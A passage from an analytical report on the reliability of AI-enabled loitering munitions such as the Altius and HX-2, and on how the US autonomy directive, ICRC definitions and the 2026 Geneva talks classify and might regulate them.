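The account from Ukraine is more serious but even less detailed. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones there in 2023, according to two of Reuters' sources. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua, summarising The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reports that fighters from Ukraine's security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets. Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024 and had not resumed by the time of the report.

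That last claim may be too broad. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply more Altius drones, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy had received them and was satisfied. The ministry was vouching for its own purchase, and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. Perhaps one service stopped using the Altius while another took newer versions for a different purpose, attacks in the Black Sea.

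Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. The number of failed flights cannot be worked out from flying hours, and Reuters could not find it out. Chomsky quotes the company's longer reply in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In it, Anduril says that a software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously and that engineers fixed it within two days. This happened at another site and does not explain the dives at Eglin. Anduril also admits that the Altius struggled with jamming early in the war. Jamming could account for many of the misses in Ukraine, but the cause of the crashes there remains unknown.

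None of this has hurt Anduril's business much. In March 2026 it won a US Army deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years, according to Fortune (2026), though the deal is not specifically for the Altius. In April, an Apache helicopter launched an Altius-700 for the first time. In August, a Black Hawk crew launched several, which found targets, exchanged data and attacked, according to Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026). The account comes from Anduril, and it is unclear whether the crew approved each target.

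### HX-2: from the catapult to the target

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a presentation prepared two months earlier inside the defence ministry of Germany, which pays for the Helsing drones that Ukraine receives. According to Kyiv Post, the presentation stated that only 25 per cent of HX-2s had managed to launch in front-line tests, and that the drones lacked the software for the promised mid-flight guidance, target recognition on video, and terminal guidance. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) mentions only "some" missing components, and adds that jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators.

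These complaints are connected, because an HX-2 without terminal guidance could not finish an attack once jamming had cut its link.

Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the launch failures on mechanical problems with the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. The same article summarises a report in the German newspaper Die Welt, which cited a Ukrainian document recording hits in only 5 of 14 cases. Die Welt attributed most of the misses to unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. It said Russian air defences played a smaller part.

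Helsing (2026) disputed Bloomberg's account the same day. It said the unit that had tested the HX-2 wanted more than 1,000 additional drones, and that hit rates in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya had been at or close to 100 per cent. The German ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

Five hits in 14 attempts is a small sample, consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 16 to 61 per cent, but a munition that nearly always hits would almost never do so badly. If both sets of figures are accurate, the conditions or the versions must have differed greatly. A test range has no front-line jamming unless the organisers add it, and crews there can wait for good weather.

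In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter saw several of these problems while with a crew near Pokrovsk. The crew chose a clear day in March, but the HX-2 had trouble connecting to the ground station, and its motor failed to start on the first attempt. After launch, clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew called off the mission. On its next mission, which the reporter did not join, the crew hit a truck, and a reconnaissance drone filmed the strike.

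By then the HX-2 could suggest targets and continue on its own once the pilot had confirmed one, so at least some of the missing software had arrived. The crew's commander said the drone still could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed.

Later reports on the HX-2 are more favourable. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed industry source who said Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. Helsing also claimed a 100 per cent strike rate in a three-week trial in Portugal, which included moving targets and complete jamming of satellite navigation. This is better evidence than a test in easy conditions, but Bloomberg's sources had complained about jammed datalinks, which are a separate problem from jammed satellite navigation.

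In mid-November 2026 the HX-2 hit hard targets with live warheads at a German test centre, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Germany's firm orders still cover only the munitions it needs for qualification. The procurement office expects to start deliveries and troop training before the end of the year, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026).

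### Unexploded KUBs in Kyiv

In March 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, photographs from Kyiv showed Russian KUB loitering munitions that had come down without exploding. The maker, ZALA Aero, had advertised software that recognised types of object, so some commentators wondered whether Russia was using autonomous weapons. But a crew can also give a KUB coordinates to fly to, and the photographs do not show which method the crews used.

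The cause of the failures is also unknown. The detonators may not have worked, Ukrainian jamming or gunfire may have brought the munitions down, or they may have lost their way and run out of power. Each munition left a live warhead in a city, where it can kill someone long after the attack.

### What automation causes, prevents and hides

The Eglin crashes and the KUBs cannot be classified without a known cause. Most of the other failures fit one of five kinds.

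| Kind of failure | Reported example | Effect of automatic flight or homing |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | HX-2 catapult and motor | Does not prevent it, and can hide it for a while |
| Lost link | HX-2 under jamming | Homing can still finish the attack, but the operator cannot see how it ends |
| Lost position | HX-2 under cloud | Can cause a wrong course, or prevent one if a second sensor corrects the position |
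| Lost or wrong target | HX-2's limited target acquisition | Prevents steering errors, but the tracker can switch to another object |
| Operator error | Risky manoeuvres with the HX-2's touch controls | Prevents poor steering but not a poor choice of target |

An autopilot hides a mechanical fault by compensating for it. If one of four motors weakens, the autopilot can drive the other three harder, and the operator sees level flight until those motors reach their limit. A pilot flying by hand would probably feel the change in the controls sooner, or at least notice having to correct constantly.

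It can be just as hard for the operator to notice that a munition has lost its position. The map shows the munition's own estimate of where it is, so its symbol may still be on the planned route when the estimate is wrong by 2 kilometres. The video might reveal the error, but only if the operator can see the ground and compares it with the map.

Operator error is the hardest category to separate from the others. If a drone crashes during a risky manoeuvre, its log will show that the operator ordered the manoeuvre, although Die Welt attributes such crashes to the controls. Responsibility is also unclear when an HX-2 suggests the wrong lorry as a target and the pilot confirms it. Both the software and the pilot have made the mistake, but an investigator who looks only at the confirmation will record a human error.

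### Scharre's argument about damage

In most of these failures, the army lost only a drone, but a failure could do far more harm. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the danger of an automated system depends on both how often it fails and how much damage it can do before a person regains control. That damage depends on the warhead and the surroundings, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition, the area the system can reach, and how long a person needs to notice and correct the fault.

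Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar seeker. A HARM missile with a faulty seeker can hit a wrong target only if one lies within the seeker's narrow view during the missile's short flight. A Harpy with the same fault can search a wide area for hours, but it can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and fired them without approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it had used them all.

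By this measure, a single Altius or HX-2 is not very dangerous. It carries one small warhead, and an operator who sees it hit the wrong lorry can choose not to launch another, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

An army does not use just one munition, though. Helsing said in January that it was delivering several hundred drones a month. Scharre points out that a software flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system, so the relevant figure is the damage they could all do together. A rough version is:

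wrong attacks before correction = launches per day × days until someone acts × share of launches that trigger the flaw

In an invented example, crews launch 300 munitions a day, and a flaw causes a wrong attack in one launch in 50. The flaw would cause 30 wrong attacks if nobody acted for five days, but six if crews recognised the pattern and stopped launching after one day. Homing after a lost link makes such a pattern hard to recognise, because each operator knows only that the picture disappeared.

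Scharre adds that people tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of operators are very unlikely to misjudge the same object in the same way. His own example of the American Patriot air-defence system somewhat weakens this argument. In March 2003 a Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, a system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot that killed the crew. US Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community. Crews with the same training can therefore share a weakness, and operators who confirm the same software's suggestions may repeat its errors.

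Drones that exchange data can also spread errors. If one Altius in a swarm labels a bus as a missile launcher and passes the label on, the others may attack the bus without misidentifying it themselves. Having a second drone check the bus with its own camera would provide some protection, but less if both drones used the same recognition software.

### Why testing misses such flaws

Shared flaws are also harder to find in trials. If an army launches 1,000 munitions a day, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing, about ten will do so each day, and hardly ever more than 20. An extreme shared flaw that appears only in conditions that occur one day in 100 could produce the same long-run average, but all 1,000 munitions would attack the wrong thing on that day and none would on the other 99.

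A tester who flew 20 of these munitions on one day would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one independent error, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the shared flaw. More flights on the same day would not raise the chance of seeing the shared flaw. The tester would need to fly in more kinds of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as cloud, snow, jamming or a weak battery, produce more than a million combinations. At ten flights a day, trying each one once would take about 287 years.

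Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Engineers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. All eight aircraft failed together because they had the same flaw and met the same condition.

He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody planned for. If each fault quickly sets off the next, people have no time to understand what is happening, so over enough years some accidents become practically certain. Better testing makes accidents rarer but cannot prevent them all.

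Successful trials are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than makers tend to suggest. Militarnyi reports that an armed Altius scored six direct hits in six missions in Utah in 2024. A munition that missed a third of the time would still score six out of six in about 9 per cent of such trials. A maker would need about 3,000 flights without a serious error to show with 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one flight in 1,000, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

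### Most failures are misses

However, a homing munition that fails usually does not hit anything important. Most of the HX-2s in the German presentation never left the catapult, which was frustrating and perhaps dangerous for crews working under Russian drones, but harmless to civilians. Unguided weapons also miss. A shell fired at long range can easily land 100 metres or more from its aim point, and a gun crew with the wrong coordinates can send a whole barrage to the wrong place.

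Flaws in software are also easier to correct than badly made shells, because the maker can update every munition. The Pokrovsk unit said that Helsing improved the HF-1, the HX-2's predecessor, after poor early results. But an update could spread a new flaw just as quickly, so armies have reason to try each version on a few munitions before installing it on thousands.

The reply works well for the HX-2 as DW describes it, with a pilot who confirms each target, but less well when software also selects the target. Gunners can estimate in advance how shells will scatter around an aim point, so a commander knows roughly which streets are at risk. A munition that selects the wrong object may fly kilometres to reach it and then hit it precisely.

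### Missing evidence on civilian harm

None of the published accounts of Altius or HX-2 failures reports a civilian death or injury. This is only mildly reassuring, because journalists learned of the failures from test documents and from soldiers and officials who may not know whom a crashed drone hit. Even for the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, investigators could not establish whether its targeting system had selected a target.

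To estimate how often homing failures harm civilians, researchers would need to know how many munitions an army launched, what the operators marked, when each munition's link failed and where it came down. Armies publish almost none of this. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that the effectiveness of weapons is restricted information, and the soldiers near Pokrovsk did not want to disclose all of the HX-2's shortcomings. This secrecy is understandable, since an opponent could exploit a known weakness. Records of civilian casualties do not provide the missing information, because doctors and police can identify an explosion but cannot tell whether a tracker switched vehicles.

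A second drone can record where a munition ends up, as one did when the HX-2 hit the truck. Crews have an obvious reason to keep footage of hits, but if they also kept footage of misses, an army could begin to count how often a munition struck something nobody had marked. It would also be more likely to notice a shared flaw before launching the next few hundred munitions.

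## How rules classify homing: the US directive and the Geneva talks

An army would find shared flaws sooner if a rule required it to record its misses or test munitions under jamming before buying them. But the strictest existing and proposed rules apply only to weapons that choose their own targets. Under the main US directive, a munition that homes by itself usually does not count as such a weapon if an operator marked the target.

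That rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that this left enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

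### What counts as selecting a target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Homing on an operator-designated target is semi-autonomous under these definitions. The directive says such a weapon may by itself track targets, point out possible ones to the operator, time the shot and guide itself onto the selected target. A SkyStriker or Switchblade whose operator marks a vehicle is therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers the dive. The directive probably does not cover an FPV that a pilot flies by hand until impact, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. Adding a homing module would bring the FPV under the directive,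 but only as a semi-autonomous weapon.

Some "fire and forget" munitions also count as semi-autonomous, although they find the target with their own seeker after launch. The crew must use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the selected targets when it switches on. A missile fired at a known radar could meet this condition.

A specific target group must be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not just any tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation it saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. At 24 kilometres an hour, they could be up to 8 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 200 square kilometres. If the swarm may search that whole circle for tanks, its search is very similar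 to a Harpy's search for radars. The directive sets no limit on how old an operator's selection can be.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 is easier to classify. According to Just Security, small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia while operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing radio contact. Parked aircraft rarely move within a few minutes, so the operators' choice was unlikely to go out of date.

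The directive classifies a weapon by what its designers and users intend, so a mistake does not change the category. If a tracker switches to the wrong lorry, the munition is still semi-autonomous, and the hit counts as an "unintended engagement". Intent is a sensible basis for deciding which designs need approval. But a weapon that needs no special approval can still hit the wrong vehicle while nobody is watching, which is one of the most worrying failures in Ukraine.

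### Which weapons need senior approval

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. The research chief must also approve it the first time, and the acquisition chief the second time. The officials check, among other things, that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target.

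Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

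The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on equipment, not people. The exemptions are meant for defence, so a loitering munition that hunts for vehicles would not qualify merely because an operator could stop it. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators, and officials must document why each weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

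Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy at the Pentagon when the 2023 version came out, has called it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That may be true in practice, but the text would allow one if the reviewers approved it.

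Outsiders cannot easily find out whether a particular weapon has been reviewed. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on individual weapons' reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make the reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. Keeping a weapon's weak points secret is reasonable, but the Pentagon could publish the number of approvals and waivers without revealing those weaknesses.

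### Four munitions under two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In a 2021 position, the ICRC explains that after a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when sensor readings match a target profile. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly where or when the weapon will attack.

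The table applies both definitions. The American column is hypothetical for weapons that US forces do not develop or use.

| Munition | US directive | Senior review | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching for any radar in its library | Autonomous | Required | Autonomous |
| Harop whose operator marks the target | Semi-autonomous | Not required, unless it also has an autonomous mode | Not autonomous |
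| Drone that loses its link after the operator marks a target | Semi-autonomous | Not required | Not autonomous while it follows the marked object |
| Drone given only an area and kinds of target | Autonomous, even if an operator can stop it | Required for use in attacks | Autonomous |

The Harpy is the clearest case, but a missile with the same seeker can be classified differently. A HARM fired at a known radar will probably find only that radar, but no procedure could give a crew the same confidence about everything a Harpy might detect in nine hours. Neither American definition mentions flight time or search area, though these affect whether a crew can plausibly have selected the target.

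The Harop's classification depends mainly on whether it has an autonomous mode, which is disputed. Under the US directive, a weapon with an autonomous mode as well as an operator-controlled one needs a senior review, even if its users plan always to keep a person in the loop. The Altius raises the same issue. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", while the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the software can attack without that decision but nobody intends to use it that way, officials could argue that no review is needed. Commanders could not switch to autonomous attacks later without approval.

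The largest gap in both definitions concerns a drone that has lost its link. Both depend on who chose the target, and a person did, perhaps 40 seconds or two minutes earlier. Neither definition covers whether anyone can still change that decision.

The earlier version of the Department of Defense directive dealt with lost links more directly than the 2023 version. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version does not state this requirement, but the practical difference may be small, because a munition designed to pick a new target after losing its link would still count as autonomous and need a senior review. Neither version prevents a drone from finishing an attack on the original target.

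The 2023 directive also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. Otherwise, they must break off or get further input from an operator. This could limit such attacks, because a drone without a link cannot get that input and would have to break off if the marked lorry left the intended area. Much would depend on the size of that area. A boundary around one stretch of road could keep the drone from following the lorry into the next village, but the drone would hardly ever have to break off if the area covered a whole district.

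The June 2026 memorandum could lead to a stricter rule. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do neither once a drone has lost its link. The Pentagon will probably not read the memorandum as a ban on homing under jamming, since that would give up one of homing's main military advantages, but it could reasonably require a limit on how long a munition may continue without contact.

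Tracking can also become target selection. Suppose the marked lorry drives under a bridge and the software must find it again. If the software looks for that lorry's particular appearance, it is still working from the operator's choice. If it accepts any lorry that comes out, it is using something close to a target profile. Neither definition sets a point at which tracking becomes selection, and an investigator would need to know how the tracker worked to tell which had occurred.

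A drone that receives only an area and a list of target types is autonomous under both definitions. The drone in the Swedish trial fits this description, and because a pilot was standing by, it would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the US directive. Russia's V2U may be a battlefield example. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and that it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. As with the Kargu-2, that ability does not show how crews used the drone in any particular attack.

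Splitting the work between machines makes classification harder. One drone's software might select a vehicle and pass it to a munition that only homes on the target it is given. The munition looks semi-autonomous if officials examine it alone, but no person selected the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. That would make this arrangement much easier to recognise.

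### What the ICRC would limit

The ICRC and the Pentagon classify most of these munitions the same way but treat them very differently. An American review can approve an autonomous weapon for almost any use. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

For the rest, it proposes limits on:

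- targets, for example only objects that are military by nature
- the area, duration and scale of use
- the setting, for example only places without civilians
- the relationship between person and machine, so that people can supervise the weapon and intervene in time

A Harpy hunting air-defence radars on an empty coast would meet the limits on targets and setting, but without a datalink it would probably fail the requirement for supervision. A drone looking for pick-up trucks would be hard to fit within the limit on targets, because a truck is military only if soldiers are using it. The limit on setting would rule out use in many of the populated areas for which makers promote loitering munitions.

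The ICRC does not specify numerical limits on area or duration. A fixed limit of, say, one hour would be easy to understand, but could be far too long over a town and needlessly short over open sea. Letting each commander set the limits would allow for such differences, but would make violations harder to prove. For a weapon that can circle for nine hours, a treaty would probably need at least a default limit that commanders had to justify exceeding.

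### Why movement alone does not count

Neither definition covers a weapon merely because it flies itself. Autonomous movement harms nobody until the weapon strikes. A definition that counted it would also be far too broad, covering most of the moving systems in the SIPRI dataset, including unarmed ones.

But mobility functions do change where a weapon can strike. A Kargu that has to stay within 10 kilometres of its ground station for radio contact can reach an area of about 314 square kilometres. If it could navigate without the link for the 36 kilometres it can fly in half an hour, that area would grow to about 4,070 square kilometres, roughly 13 times as much, and its targeting functions could stay the same. A Geran that navigates by camera may be able to reach a city that jamming used to protect.

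A drone that flies to preset coordinates is also outside both definitions, however far it travels, because a person chose the place. It does not become an autonomous weapon if a false satellite signal diverts it into a school. The directive lists spoofing among the causes of failure, and its requirement to keep attacks within the intended area applies to semi-autonomous weapons too. That requirement is a more practical way to deal with route control than expanding the definition of autonomy, because it makes the planner responsible for how far the munition can stray and what it does when it can no longer determine its position.

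### Geneva: thirteen years and a weaker mandate

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by 2026. After a week of talks, the convention's 128 parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop rules that may not be binding.

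Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says countries are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which could be a treaty or something weaker. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a November 2026 article in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draw up the text. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the target year and quotes a diplomat who complained that military powers had imposed many obstacles.

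Some headlines reported a collapse and others an agreement, and both were partly right. The conference did not agree to the treaty negotiations that most states wanted. But the expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument, which is a small step forward from its previous task of only formulating elements of a possible one.

| State or group | Position at the talks |
|---|---|
| More than 100 states | A new binding law |
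| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within one year |
| Russia | Against a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty |
| United States | A five-year path to a non-binding agreement |
| Israel | Against a binding treaty |

Mills (2026) reports Israel's position in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, and The Science Diplomat reports the American proposal. Reports differ on who was responsible for the outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. Russia's objections seem to have decided the outcome on the final night, but the American proposal shows that the United States also resisted a treaty.

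In a 2018 paper for the talks, China, by contrast, described the weapons that concerned it as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any loitering munition has all of these features, so a ban based on them would leave out almost every weapon discussed so far.

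The experts' 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An operator who marks a lorry for a homing munition has exercised judgement, and arguably still has control while the link works. After the link fails, only the earlier judgement is left. The American directive requires only appropriate "judgment", which is easier to reconcile with such an attack. Governments could also disagree about what "context-appropriate" means. One could argue that an attack in open country needs no abort command, and another that every attack needs one.

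Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of the 128 parties could block the text in 2028 as well. States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. That would avoid a Russian veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. If Russia, Israel and the United States stayed out, it would not cover the makers of the Geran, the Harpy or the Switchblade.

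### The case for a treaty

Bode and Watts want binding rules that preserve direct human assessment of each specific target. Their best argument is that armies still largely say they do this. Most makers advertise a human in the loop, so a treaty could protect a common standard before jamming, competition and larger numbers of munitions weaken it. Agreement would be much harder once armies depend on weapons that select their own targets.

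Such a treaty would ban sending a drone to attack any matching vehicle in an area. It would also ban the Harpy's basic way of working, unless negotiators made an exception for radars. Homing on a marked target could remain legal if the operator had really assessed it, but the treaty would need to specify how long that assessment stays valid after the link fails. The limits on area and duration that Bode and Watts also recommend would restrict route control, at least where no person will see the target.

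Enforcement is the treaty's greatest weakness, because outside observers can't easily tell which mode a weapon is in. Altmann's proposal to preserve mission records would help, but governments that dislike the treaty are unlikely to share them.

### The case for existing law

Russia has long argued at the talks that existing law is sufficient, and other military powers have made similar arguments. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. These duties apply whether a person steers the weapon or it homes by itself. States can also review whether new weapons are legal before using them, as the Department of Defense requires for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

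The case for regulating the effects of weapons rather than their technology is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. The drone that hit the Inkom business centre in Kyiv had an operator and a working video link, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the attack. Existing law, however, already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian buildings. Rules about effects may also last longer than definitions of a technology that changes every year. A strict rule against homing could push armies back to less accurate weapons that more often miss their targets and hit nearby houses.

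But relying on existing law would leave the timing of homing and route control to each army. The law does not specify how many seconds a drone may continue without a link, how far it may follow a marked vehicle, or how large an area one attack can cover. Governments review their own weapons, mostly in secret, and reviewers who assess a weapon before purchase cannot judge an attack that happens years later.

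The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more detailed national rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that its draft defence bill would write the senior review into law. Systems would also need human supervision, ways to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central register would record failures and near misses. If Congress applied the intervention rule to homing munitions, it would have to decide whether an abort command that stops working under jamming would satisfy it. The version the House committee approved leaves more to the Pentagon.

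### The case for certification

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed certifying systems before purchase. A government has the most influence over a manufacturer before it pays, and it can set conditions for its own purchases without waiting for 128 countries to agree. Certifiers could also examine test results that a company or army would never publish.

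A useful certificate for homing would depend on how often the tracker switches objects, whether it detects that it has lost the target, and what the munition does when the link fails. To assess route control, testers could feed the munition false satellite signals and measure how far it strays before it detects the error. These tests would address the failures that definitions of autonomy do not cover, and could apply equally to semi-autonomous weapons.

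Certification would not settle whether a person should choose each target. A weapon that selects vehicles by itself could pass every technical test, and a well-tested munition could still go to a careless operator. Testers also could not try every combination of weather, jamming and faults. Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut two-thirds of the budget of the office that would oversee testing under the Senate bill, which would make thorough checks harder. Software updates would add to the work, because a certificate for one version of a tracker is weak evidence about the version crews install a month later.
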